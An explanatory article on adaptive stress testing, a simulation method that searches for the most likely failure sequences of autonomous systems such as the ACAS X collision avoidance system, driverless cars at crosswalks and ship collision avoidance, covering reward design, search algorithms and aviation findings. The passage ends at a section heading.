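# Adaptive stress testing: finding rare failures of autonomous systems in simulation

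## Why rare failures need a directed search

Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses simulation to find the most likely ways an autonomous system, such as a self-driving truck or an aircraft's collision avoidance computer, could fail. An algorithm controls events that would normally happen by chance, such as a gust of wind or another driver's swerve, and learns by trial and error to find the most probable sequence that ends in an accident. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and three colleagues introduced the method in 2015 and tried it on prototypes of ACAS X, the system designed to replace TCAS, which warns pilots of an impending collision.

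The method exists because good systems seldom fail, which makes their remaining faults hard for testers to find. Kochenderfer, who teaches aeronautics at Stanford, told Stanford University (2025) that decades of small improvements and repeated testing have made an airliner at cruising altitude one of the safest places to be.

### A car at a crosswalk

A driverless car approaches a crosswalk at 40 kilometers per hour while a pedestrian waits at the curb. The software that decides when to brake is the *system under test*. The *simulator* is the program that runs this software together with its surroundings (the road, the pedestrian, the car's sensors), perhaps in steps of a tenth of a second.

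Chance enters at every step. The pedestrian hesitates or speeds up, and the sensor misplaces her by a few centimeters. These are *disturbances*, the random things that the tester may vary. The *disturbance model* is the probability distribution over them. Small sensor errors are common, half-meter errors are rare, and a pedestrian who sprints into the road is rarer still. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) explains that testers can build such a model from expert knowledge or fit it to data. The *failure event* is the outcome the tester is looking for, defined in advance. Here, it is the car touching the pedestrian. If a run ends without a failure, the *miss distance* measures how close it came to one, for instance as the smallest gap between bumper and pedestrian.

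To find the failure, the tester has to examine the car and pedestrian together over time, not just the braking software, because a late decision to brake does no harm if the pedestrian stays put. The number of possible disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the length of the simulation. If each step allowed only ten disturbances, a five-second simulation with 50 steps would allow 10<sup>50</sup> sequences.

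### The arithmetic of rare events

The obvious approach is *Monte Carlo simulation*, which runs the simulator many times with disturbances drawn at random from the disturbance model and counts the failures. The share of runs that fail estimates the *failure probability*.

Suppose that probability is one in 100,000. A fleet that met a million such crosswalks a day would hit about ten people a day. A tester would see about one failure per 100,000 runs on average, but the chance that the first 100,000 runs contain no failure is 0.99999 raised to the power 100,000, or about 37%.

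Measuring the failure rate takes far more runs than finding one failure. If *p* is the failure probability and *n* the number of runs, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of *p*, is about 1/√(*np*). Since *np* is the expected number of failures, precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester has seen. An error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes 10 million runs if one run in 100,000 fails. An error of 5% requires 40 million runs.

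If the failure probability is *p*, the chance of *n* runs in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean runs. So 10,000 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of one in 3,300, thirty times the true rate in this example. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean runs.

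Whether these numbers are prohibitive depends on how long each run takes. At one second per run, 10 million runs take 116 days on one processor and under three hours on a thousand. At one minute per run, which is plausible for a simulator that renders camera images and runs a full driving program, they take 19 years on one processor and a week on a thousand. Monte Carlo simulation may therefore be feasible when one run in 100,000 fails. When one in a billion fails, it needs ten thousand times as many runs, and in principle they must be repeated after every revision of the software. Engineers also want failures to examine and fix, but nothing goes wrong in nearly all Monte Carlo runs.

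Importance sampling is one way to speed this up. The tester draws disturbances from a distribution that makes failures more common, then reweights the results to recover the true rate. Lee and colleagues grant that this improves on direct sampling, but object that it ignores the step-by-step structure of the problem. If a run has already brought the pedestrian into the car's path, it is better to continue from there than to start over.

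### What proof, sampling and falsification can each conclude

*Formal verification* is meant to give a stronger guarantee than any number of runs can. The engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and a property it should have, and an algorithm tries to prove that the property holds in every case the model allows. Some of these algorithms also return a counterexample when the property is false. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill, Kyle Julian and Kochenderfer, presents an algorithm for verifying neural networks that illustrates both what formal verification can achieve and how hard it is.

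The networks consist of ReLU nodes, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero if it is not. Each node is therefore either active or inactive. Once every node's state is fixed, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, which computers handle well, but there are far too many combinations of states to check one by one. Katz and colleagues tested *Reluplex* on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes, which makes 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. Reluplex avoids most of them by guessing a node's state only when it has to and backtracking if the guess leads to a contradiction. It can often ignore a node altogether. This let the team verify networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

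Steve Eglash described two of the results in *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI* (2019), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). In one scenario, an intruding drone approaches from the left, and the network should advise a strong right turn. The researchers proved in 1.5 hours that it always does. In a harder scenario, the two drones fly at different altitudes and the network has already advised a weak left turn, so it should advise either another weak left or no change of course. After 11 hours, the researchers found a counterexample, an input for which the network gave the wrong advice. A different network later corrected the error.

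The 1.5-hour proof establishes more than any number of clean runs could, because 3/*n* never reaches zero. But it covers only what one network advises at one instant. Whether two aircraft pass each other safely depends on many successive pieces of advice, noisy sensor readings, and what the other aircraft does. Lee and colleagues argue that exhaustive methods are hard to apply to systems of that size, and that people who use them usually simplify the model or verify only part of the system. The proof then applies only to that simplified model or part. When a theorem prover finds no proof, the engineer often learns nothing about whether the property holds.

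Monte Carlo simulation has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It requires only a simulator that can produce the next state from the current one, so a tester can run the real software, however large, without writing equations for it. It produces a failure rate with an error bar, which is what a regulator or an insurer would most like to have. That rate depends on the disturbance model, so it will be too low if real pedestrians are more erratic than the modeled ones.

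*Falsification* uses optimization to search for a single run that violates the safety requirement, without trying to prove the system safe or estimate its failure rate. Many falsification tools rely on a *robustness* score, which measures by how much a run satisfied the requirement and is negative if the run violated it. The tool changes the inputs, keeps the changes that lower the score, and tries again. S-TaLiRo, one of the tools that Lee and colleagues discuss, does this with general-purpose optimization methods. A run that violates the requirement proves that the failure exists, at least in the simulator, and the engineer can replay it.

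An unsuccessful search is much harder to interpret. It shows only that this tool, with these settings, didn't find a failure, not that the system is safe. After 300,000 Monte Carlo runs without a failure, a tester can use the 3/*n* bound to state a limit on the failure rate. The bound doesn't apply to 300,000 attempts by a falsification tool, because it assumes runs drawn at random from the disturbance model and the optimizer picks its runs by other means.

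### The most likely failure

Falsification can also be too easy. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018), a case study on autonomous driving, illustrates this with the most natural requirement for a car, "do not crash", which is simple to write down and trivial to violate. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the autonomous car's lane at the last moment. No driving software could avoid that collision, so an engineer learns very little from a hundred variations on it.

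So a tester needs a way to separate the interesting crashes from the pointless ones. One option is to look for crashes that were avoidable. The 2018 case study leans toward this option. It combines falsification with methods for constructing a controller that provably satisfies the requirement, which gives the tester a standard for judging the real controller. AST uses probability instead. It searches for the sequence of disturbances that is most likely, under the disturbance model, among all those that end in the failure event.

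Suppose the car's sensor errors are independent at each step and follow a bell curve. One crash requires a single freak error of five standard deviations. Another requires ten errors of one standard deviation each, all in the same direction, so that the car increasingly overestimates its distance from the pedestrian. In both cases every other error is zero. An error of *x* standard deviations contributes a factor of e<sup>−*x*²/2</sup> to the likelihood of the sequence, so the freak error scores e<sup>−12.5</sup> and the slow drift scores e<sup>−5</sup>. The drift is about 1,800 times more likely, even though no single reading in it would look odd. A search for the lowest robustness score would still choose the freak error if it produced the harder impact.

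Lee and colleagues stress that AST searches for the most likely failure, whereas existing falsification algorithms search for the one with the lowest robustness. AST's use of reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves its choices by trial and error in pursuit of a reward, does not set it apart, since other researchers had already applied reinforcement learning to falsification.

AST, in the form Lee and colleagues give it, does not distinguish between degrees of failure. Once a sequence ends in a collision, all further effort goes into making the sequence more probable, so a scrape counts the same as a fatal impact. A tester who cares about severity has to build it into the failure event, for example by counting only impacts above a certain speed. A crash that ranks as likely may also be one the system could not have avoided. If the disturbance model treats last-moment swerves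 as fairly common, AST will return crashes caused by them. The ranking therefore depends heavily on a model that the tester had to estimate.

### Testing at the Stanford Center for AI Safety

Three of the five people behind Reluplex were also on the early team of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which the wiki page *Timeline of AI safety* dates to 2018. The center's *Affiliates Program*, an undated document for prospective corporate members, lists four professors as the team: Barrett and Dill, who work on formal verification; Kochenderfer, who works on decisions under uncertainty; and Dorsa Sadigh, who designs robots and vehicles that interact with people. The center is separate from HAI, the institute that published Eglash's article, though Stanford University listed the center as a partner when it announced HAI.

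According to the document, researchers understand the algorithms that train AI systems quite well, but the resulting systems are very hard to reason about. The center considers this unsatisfactory wherever safety is at stake. Its agenda has three themes: formal techniques; learning and control, which covers safe exploration and safe planning; and transparency, which covers fairness, explanation, and the diagnosis and repair of faulty systems.

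The document lists "automatic test-case generation" under formal techniques, along with formal specification, verification, and the analysis of adversarial robustness (whether small, deliberate changes to an input can make a system go wrong). AST fits that description, although the document doesn't mention it by name. AST doesn't prove anything, but a directed search needs an exact definition of failure, just as a proof does, and it produces counterexamples like the one Reluplex found after 11 hours. In a later edition of the document, the Stanford Center for AI Safety keeps the three themes and the place of test-case generation within them.

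By 2026 the center had redrawn the map. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026), last updated on February 5, sets out five research areas:

- autonomous and safety-critical systems
- verification, validation and assurance
- foundation model safety, which deals with large language models and other generative AI
- human-AI collaboration and oversight
- trustworthy AI, governance and policy

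Validation, previously the last line of a list, is now part of an area's name. The area covers testing methods, formal verification and certification frameworks, and its one-line description still refers to mathematical methods to *prove* that systems behave as intended. The center's faculty also teach a course called Validation of Safety-Critical Systems.

These headings are only a rough guide to the center's work. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's home page lists a different five, which keep the three original themes, add governance and human-AI interaction, and omit validation. None of the four flagship projects on the center's *Research* pages is about stress testing, though one uses Marabou, a formal verification tool, to train safe controllers for vehicles. The individual researchers are a better guide. The *Our People* page lists Kochenderfer as a co-director alongside Barrett and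 the navigation specialist Grace Gao. Postdoctoral scholars there give their subjects as "learning-based failure testing of cyberphysical systems" and "machine learning for safety validation", and one master's student works on the falsification of autonomous agents.

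## How to set up and run an adaptive stress test

Before running an adaptive stress test, a tester who already has a simulator must decide six things: what counts as a failure, which disturbances to vary and how likely each one is, how to measure a near miss, how to combine these into a reward, which search algorithm to use, and when to stop the search. The first four deserve at least as much care as the algorithm, because a good algorithm will maximize a badly designed reward just as efficiently as a well-designed one.

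### The failure event

For ACAS X, Lee and colleagues used a standard aviation definition of a near mid-air collision (NMAC): two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

Failure is harder to define in road traffic. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) counted any collision between a car and a pedestrian at a crosswalk as a failure. In two of their three scenarios, the search steered a pedestrian into the car. The researchers blamed the pedestrian, so these crashes gave the car's designers nothing to fix. The third scenario exposed a real fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they had stepped off the curb. The researchers propose counting only crashes for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal model of blame.

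A definition of failure can also be too narrow. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a ship's collision avoidance system against two other ships that the search controlled. They counted collisions with the tested ship and long departures from its route as failures, since a ship can avoid every collision and still fail at its job. If the other two ships hit each other, the run ended but was not counted as a failure.

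### The disturbances and their model

The search can find only failures that the chosen disturbances can cause. In the ACAS X tests, the pilots' maneuvers were random and the sensors were noiseless, so the search could not have found an NMAC caused by a bad altitude reading. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities of those maneuvers from a statistical model fitted to radar records of US airspace.

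The crosswalk study varied six numbers per pedestrian at each step: two components of acceleration, two of the error in the car's estimate of position, and two of the error in its estimate of velocity. All six followed bell curves centered on zero, so the average pedestrian keeps walking. Koren and colleagues concede that a real pedestrian's behavior might depend on where the car is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention.

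When nobody has measured a sensor's real noise, a specification can replace the measurement. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) did this for a self-driving truck in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. Their standard deviation for the perceived distance to the vehicle ahead is 1 meter plus 2% of that distance, or 2 meters at a range of 50 meters. They treat this as an upper bound, so a sensor that meets the specification should do no worse. The "most likely" failure is therefore the most likely one for a sensor that barely meets the specification.

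Another assumption to check, made by Lee and colleagues, is that disturbances are independent from one step to the next, given the simulator's state. If a real sensor's errors persist, the model underestimates the probability of a slow drift, and the search will rank it too low.

A poor choice of disturbances can often be recognized from the paths it produces. Sitorus and colleagues criticize earlier maritime tests in which the search set the other ship's acceleration at short, fixed intervals, which could produce jerky courses and ships that continually steered at their target. Their own search instead gives the ship a waypoint and picks the next one only when the ship has reached it.

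### The miss distance

Nearly all early runs end safely, and without a miss distance the search algorithm would rate them all equally bad. Lee and colleagues used the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point. They call this a good measure, but it doesn't fully match the definition of an NMAC. Two aircraft at the same altitude and 510 feet apart are 10 feet short of an NMAC. Two aircraft with one 150 feet directly above the other are 50 feet short, yet that run scores much better. Dividing the horizontal and vertical separations by their respective NMAC limits would correct the order.

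The time at which the miss distance is measured also matters. The crosswalk study measured the distance between car and pedestrian at the end of the run, whereas Warner and colleagues took the minimum over the whole run. With the first method, the score can hide a miss of a few centimeters if the pedestrian walks on for two seconds before the run ends. A sign of a bad miss distance is that the search keeps improving its score without getting any nearer to a failure.

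### The objective and the reward

Write *x<sub>t</sub>* for the disturbance at step *t*, *s<sub>t</sub>* for the state of the simulator, and *E* for the set of failure states. AST looks for the disturbances that

maximize ∏ *p*(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*), subject to the final state being in *E*.

The product runs over every step before the end. Reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of rewards, so Lee and colleagues translate the objective into three rewards:

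- *R<sub>E</sub>*, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure
- −*d*, where *d* is the miss distance, if the run ends without one
- log *p*(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*) at every other step

The sum of the logs is the log of the product, and the logarithm is an increasing function, so the failing path with the largest sum also has the largest product. Lee and colleagues mistakenly attribute this step to the logarithm's "convexity". The logarithm is concave, and the step requires only that it increases. This argument applies only to comparisons between failing paths. Whether a failing path outranks a safe one depends on *R<sub>E</sub>*.

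In a hypothetical example, each of three disturbances comes from a standard normal distribution, so a disturbance of size *x* has a log density of about −0.92 − *x*²/2.

| Path | Disturbances | Outcome | Sum of logs | Total if *R<sub>E</sub>* = 0 | Total if *R<sub>E</sub>* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | crash | −4.26 | −4.26 | 95.74 |
| B | 3, 0, 0 | crash | −7.26 | −7.26 | 92.74 |
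| C | 0, 0, 0 | misses by 1 meter | −2.76 | −3.76 | −3.76 |

A scores 3 higher than B in both columns, so its probability density is e³, or about 20, times B's. But with *R<sub>E</sub>* = 0, C scores highest, although it is an ordinary run in which nothing goes wrong. With *R<sub>E</sub>* = 100, A scores highest, as it should.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, get the same effect by giving a failure a reward of zero and a safe run a large penalty, −α − β*f*, where *f* is an optional guide such as the miss distance. A very large penalty protects against outcomes like C, but it can make the search give too little weight to likelihood. Warner and colleagues tried several values of α on the truck, training for 300 runs each. With α = 500, 45% of runs ended in a collision, and the average log-probability was −2,465. With α = 10,000, 96% did, and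 the average was −5,360. The trend isn't smooth (1,000 gave 72% and 5,000 gave 55%), so the individual numbers deserve little weight. The Stanford AI Lab describes a similar compromise in black-box testing generally. Ideally, probability would count only once a path fails, but an objective that mixes the two may be easier to optimize.

For continuous disturbances, *p* is also a density, so its value depends on the units. Under a standard normal, each step lowers the total reward by at least 0.92, which favors early crashes over late ones. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the density at the center is about 40, so an undisturbed step adds its log, about 3.7, to the reward, which favors longer runs.

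The crosswalk studies avoid this by using the Mahalanobis distance *M*, the number of standard deviations between a disturbance and its average. It is zero for an average disturbance in any units. But summing −*M* no longer ranks paths by likelihood. In the example, A and B tie at −3. The 2018 study's reward per step was −log(1 + *M*), which gives A −2.08 and B −1.39, so the path with the single extreme disturbance scores higher. A reward of −*M*²/2 per step would restore the right order, provided the standard deviations stay fixed.

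### Software with hidden state

The Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X to Lee and colleagues as a compiled program. Its advice depended on its memory of past observations, which they could not read or set. Most search methods need to return to a promising point in the simulation and try a different continuation, which seems to require saving and restoring that memory.

In a *seed-action simulator*, the search controls only the random seed, which fixes the output of the simulator's random number generator. At each step, the search supplies a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model and then advances one step. The simulator returns the likelihood of the disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the list of seeds that led to a state identifies it, and the search can return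 to that state by restarting the simulator and replaying them.

This works only if all the randomness in the simulator comes from that generator. Replaying one list of seeds twice and comparing the runs is a sensible first check. Seeds also have no meaningful order, so seed 4,001 may produce a completely different gust from seed 4,000, and the search can't refine a good disturbance by making small changes to its seed.

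### Monte Carlo tree search

Lee and colleagues search over seeds with a version of *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that builds a tree of the choices it has tried and spends more of its runs on the better branches. Each iteration is one complete run from the initial state:

1. At each point in the tree, the algorithm decides whether to try a new seed. It does so if it has tried fewer than *kN*<sup>α</sup> seeds there, where *N* is the number of visits and *k* and α are settings (this α has nothing to do with the penalty above). With the ACAS X settings of 0.5 and 0.85, a point with 100 visits has about 25 seeds. This is *progressive widening*. Without it, the algorithm would almost never try the same seed twice and so would never learn which ones are good.
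2. Otherwise it selects the existing seed with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(log *N* / *n*). *Q* is the average reward that followed this seed, and *n* is how often the algorithm has tried it. The second term is a bonus for neglected seeds, and *c* sets its size.
3. On reaching a state that isn't in the tree, it adds the state and finishes the run with random seeds. This *rollout* is ordinary Monte Carlo simulation from that point on.
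4. It then goes back along the path and updates the averages.
5. If the run's total reward is the highest so far, it saves the entire list of seeds. The best run will probably end in a rollout, and the tree keeps no record of those steps.

If *c* is too small for the scale of the rewards, the algorithm settles on the first decent branch. If it is too large, the search is close to random.

### Deep reinforcement learning

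The alternative is to train a neural network to choose the disturbances. In the 2018 crosswalk study, the network took in the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car and output the center of a bell curve, from which the program drew the next disturbance. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm adjusted the network so that disturbances that had led to high rewards became more likely.

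The car approached at 25 miles per hour, under the control of a simple driving model that treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to follow. Koren and colleagues compared the network with tree search from three starting positions:

| Start | Tree search: simulator steps | Network: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Tree search: reward without sensor noise | Network: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
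| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's center | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from it | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

They conclude that the network needs less than 1% of the steps that tree search needs. That is true of the first and last rows, but in the middle row the figure is 43%. The tree search counts are also the average for a single run multiplied by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. A single run took about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps in the three scenarios. Compared with a single run, the network took 6 and 16 times fewer steps in the two harder scenarios, while tree search found a crash in far fewer steps in the easy one.

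The network's advantage in reward is more convincing, though much of it comes from sensor noise. One seed sets every disturbance in a step, so tree search couldn't remove the noise while keeping a useful pedestrian movement, and many small errors added up. The same coupling was a disadvantage with two pedestrians, because tree search couldn't change one pedestrian's movement without changing the other's.

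The network's drawback was that it needed to read the simulator's state. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) replaced it with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step and needs only its own previous disturbance and the starting conditions. This lets a single network cover a range of starting positions and speeds. They divided a five-dimensional range into 32 regions. Tree search, run at the center of each region, found crashes in 21, and separate recurrent networks found them in 30. The single network found crashes from 25 of the centers, and in all 32 regions when it could start anywhere inside them. Its crashes were also more likely on average. Sitorus and colleagues chose a recurrent network for a similar reason, since tree search works well on one case but produces nothing that a tester can reuse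 on the next.

### Sparse rewards and expensive simulators

Sometimes no useful miss distance exists. The likelihood reward then steers the search away from failures, because a mature system fails only after unlikely disturbances and each one lowers the reward. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) used Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are very rare. Go-Explore keeps a pool of situations it has reached. It picks one, favoring promising and rarely visited ones, returns to it by replaying the same actions, and explores from there.

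When miss distance guided the search and crashes were easy to find, the neural network found the most likely failures. In a harder scenario without a miss distance, it found no failures in 100 iterations, while tree search and Go-Explore both did. When the researchers doubled the number of steps to 100, only Go-Explore found a failure. The pedestrian also started farther away in the harder scenarios, so the lack of a miss distance may not be the only reason the network did poorly.

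Go-Explore's crashes were not especially likely, so Koren and Kochenderfer added a second phase, the *backward algorithm*. It starts a few steps before a known crash and trains a network to cause a crash from there, then repeatedly moves the starting point back until the network can cause one from the beginning. The network can depart from the original path, so it can find a more likely one. The backward algorithm improved the results of all three methods.

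The backward algorithm can also carry a failure from a fast, crude simulator to a slower, detailed one. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, found crashes in a crude simulator and then used each as the starting example in a detailed one. If the algorithm moves the starting point back five times in a row without finding a crash, it rejects the example as an artifact of the crude simulator. Across four comparisons, this method took between 4.7% and 44.1% of the detailed simulation steps that a direct search needed.

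The crude steps also take computing time, however. In one comparison, the method saved 26,200 detailed steps but added 112,000 crude ones, so it saves time overall only if a crude step takes less than about a quarter as long as a detailed one. A crude step can easily be that much faster when the detailed simulator is industrial software. NVIDIA's DriveSim, for example, took 10 hours to run 4,060 steps, or about nine seconds each. At that speed, the longest direct search in the study, at 135,000 steps, would take two weeks. The method may miss failures that have no counterpart in the crude simulator, as Koren and colleagues acknowledge.

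### When to stop

Most of the searches above stop after a fixed number of iterations. Lee and colleagues used 2,000 for each two-aircraft encounter, with up to 50 steps in each. Stopping at the first crash would take less computation, but it would turn AST into ordinary falsification.

The best way to decide when to stop a search is to check whether the reward is still rising. In the comparison over 32 regions, the general network leveled off after about 100 iterations, while the separate networks were still improving after 500. A search can also level off at a mediocre answer, so it is useful to repeat it with a different random start. The algorithm returns its highest-scoring path whether or not that path fails, so the tester has to check. If the path doesn't fail, either no failure was reachable from that starting point or the search missed it, and the tester can't tell which from the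 output.

### Searching for differences between two systems

Engineers replacing an old system often want to know where the new one is worse. Differential adaptive stress testing (DAST) looks for these cases by searching both systems at once. Running AST on the new system alone and replaying each failure on the old one might find only failures that the two share, because the search would ignore the old system. Lee and colleagues run two copies of the simulator side by side, identical except that one contains the system under test and the other the baseline, and feed both the same seeds. Together, the copies form one larger seed-action simulator, so tree search works on it unchanged.

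The reward has five parts:

- +*R<sub>E</sub>* if the system under test fails
- −*d*₁, its miss distance, if it finishes safely
- −*R<sub>E</sub>* if the baseline fails
- +*d*₂, the baseline's miss distance, if the baseline finishes safely
- the log-likelihoods of both simulators' disturbances, at each step until both have finished

Each simulator adds its final reward to the total once, then pauses until the other finishes. The total is highest for likely runs in which the system under test fails and the baseline stays far from failure.

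If *R<sub>E</sub>* is too small, rewarding runs in which the old system stays "well clear" can make a run without a failure score higher than a run with one. Suppose *R<sub>E</sub>* is 1,000 and distances are in feet. A run in which the new system fails and the old one misses by 600 feet scores 1,600 before likelihoods are counted. A run in which the new system misses by 600 feet and the old one by 5,000 scores 4,400, even though it contains no failure. So *R<sub>E</sub>* has to be large compared with the whole range of miss distances.

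The shared seeds don't guarantee identical conditions either. Once the two systems give different advice, the aircraft follow different paths, and the same seed can produce different pilot maneuvers. An engineer who finds a failure in only one simulator should check when the two runs diverged and whether the later disturbances still match, because the new system may have failed only because it faced harsher disturbances.

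## What the method found in aviation, and who has taken it up

ACAS X was the first system tested with AST, and it is still the best documented case. Lee and colleagues were on the team that validated it, and they reported their findings to its developers while the design could still change.

### What the system tells pilots to do

Airborne collision avoidance is the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control. TCAS and ACAS X both track nearby aircraft by querying their transponders. They first issue a traffic alert to warn the pilot that another aircraft is close. If a collision could be 20 to 40 seconds away, they issue a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". They can later strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse it. When both aircraft carry such a system, the systems exchange messages so that one aircraft climbs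 and the other descends.

TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and applies a large set of handwritten rules to choose its advice. ACAS X instead looks up the situation in a table of costs, which its designers computed in advance by working backward from the moment of collision, with a high cost for a collision and a low one for an alert. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Sydney Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains the change: as traffic grew, TCAS issued too many needless alerts, and even small changes to its rules required extensive analysis.

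Neither system can prevent every NMAC. Pilots take several seconds to react, and if two aircraft are each moving vertically toward the other at 70 feet per second, the gap between them shrinks by 700 feet in five seconds. Each system also has to estimate the other aircraft's vertical speed from altitude reports in 25-foot steps. Earlier alerts would help with both problems, but many would be false alarms, and pilots who get too many stop trusting the system.

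### Two aircraft

Both simulated aircraft carried the prototype from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Their starting positions and the pilots' maneuvers came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's radar-based model. The sensors were noiseless, and pilots obeyed every advisory perfectly, five seconds after the first one and three seconds after any later one. The search could vary only how the pilots flew, and while an advisory was active, only their turns and airspeed.

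Lee and colleagues searched from 100 starting positions, which they drew from a distribution that favors NMACs, and found one in 18 cases.

In one of these, the aircraft are turning toward each other, which leaves less time to avoid a collision. ACAS X advises the first aircraft to climb, which is reasonable at that moment. Before the pilot responds, the two aircraft cross in altitude, so the first aircraft is now below the second and climbs toward it. ACAS X reverses the advisory, but the pilot again needs time to respond, and the NMAC occurs 36 seconds into the encounter.

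Other failures involved a fast turn combined with a steep descent, or a pilot who at first did the opposite of the advisory's instruction, although ACAS X coped with most cases of such pilot responses. In a few encounters, an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived at another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think such maneuvers are even rarer than their model implies, because the simulator left out the traffic alerts that would have warned the pilot. ACAS X could guard against them by intervening earlier, but it would then issue more alerts in ordinary traffic.

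### Three aircraft

For the three-aircraft tests, Lee and colleagues spaced the aircraft evenly around a circle and pointed them all at the center, which they would reach after about 40 seconds. This geometry is artificial, unlike that of the radar-based encounters. The search found an NMAC in 25 of 100 cases.

Several of these came from a flaw in the coordination messages, which determine only which of two aircraft goes over the other. With three aircraft, the pairwise agreements usually produce a consistent order: the top one climbs, the bottom one descends, and the middle one, which has received conflicting messages, stays level. But the agreements can also form a circle, in which A goes over B, B over C, and C over A. Then every aircraft receives conflicting messages, and ACAS X gives all three the same vertical rate. The aircraft follow it and converge without gaining any vertical separation.

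The developers already knew about this problem, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it. The result is therefore good evidence that AST can find a real design flaw without any hint of where to look.

### Where ACAS X does worse than TCAS

Lee and colleagues then used DAST, which rewards a failure in one system and safety in the other, to compare a later prototype of ACAS X with TCAS. They searched for cases where only ACAS X failed and for cases where only TCAS failed, and kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each starting encounter.

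| | ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | TCAS fails, ACAS X does not |
|---|---|---|
| Starting encounters searched | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Paths kept | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Paths with an NMAC | 28 | 39 |
| Starting encounters behind those NMACs | 10 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues emphasize that DAST found 39% more NMACs for TCAS. The last row is a better comparison because paths from the same start may be nearly identical. It favors ACAS X more strongly, but the numbers are small. If each of the 32 starts had been equally likely to expose a failure in either system, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20.

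The individual failures are more informative than the count. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which helps it avoid needless alerts. In one encounter, an aircraft turns while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and TCAS warns both pilots early enough but ACAS X doesn't. When TCAS fails and ACAS X doesn't, the cause often involves TCAS reversing its advisories. In one such encounter, TCAS issues advisories just as the aircraft cross in altitude, then reverses them. The reversal and the pilots' delayed responses lead to a second and a third crossing, and the third is an NMAC. ACAS X issues its advisories slightly earlier in that encounter and doesn't reverse them.

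To find out which system is safer overall, a tester needs Monte Carlo simulation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory had run it on the same two versions:

| Dataset | Encounters | NMAC probability, TCAS | NMAC probability, ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM (the US radar model) | 5,956,128 | 2.179 in 10,000 | 1.744 in 10,000 |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.361 in 10,000 | 3.627 in 10,000 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 410.6 in 10,000 | 187.3 in 10,000 |

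On the first dataset, the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is 20% lower with ACAS X. If every encounter had equal weight, that would be about 1,040 NMACs instead of 1,300, a gap far too large to be chance. In a separate dataset, ACAS X cut the number of alerts by 52%. DAST couldn't have produced these figures, but they don't show that fast climbs are a weak spot.

Lee and colleagues also gave tree search and Monte Carlo simulation equal time on the same laptop, with 100 two-aircraft starting encounters. Tree search found more NMACs as the time limit rose, while Monte Carlo found none at any limit they tried. Monte Carlo had found many in the larger comparison, where each run was a new encounter and dangerous starting positions came up now and then. In the laptop test, the 100 starting positions were fixed and only the pilots' maneuvers could vary, so the result shows only that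 tree search is much better at finding a failure from a given start.

### How to read these numbers

The 18% and 25% are the shares of searches that succeeded. Each search made 1,000 or 2,000 attempts to bring about an NMAC, so these figures don't measure how often NMACs happen in flight. According to Katz and colleagues, jet transports now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, and fewer than one NMAC in ten is a collision. The other 82 two-aircraft encounters are not known to be safe, because the search may have missed a failure.

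The likelihoods are also easy to misread. Lee and colleagues give the altitude-crossing failure a probability density of 5.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup>. A density depends on the units used, so this is not the probability of that encounter. The fast-climb failure has a density of 2.7 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, which is similar to the NMAC probabilities in the table only by coincidence.

Lee and colleagues judged many of the failures to be operationally very rare, including all 28 in which only ACAS X failed. In one case, they could not say how the aircraft would have reached their starting positions. The prototypes, versions 0.8.5 and 0.10.3, were not the final product.

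### A flight management system

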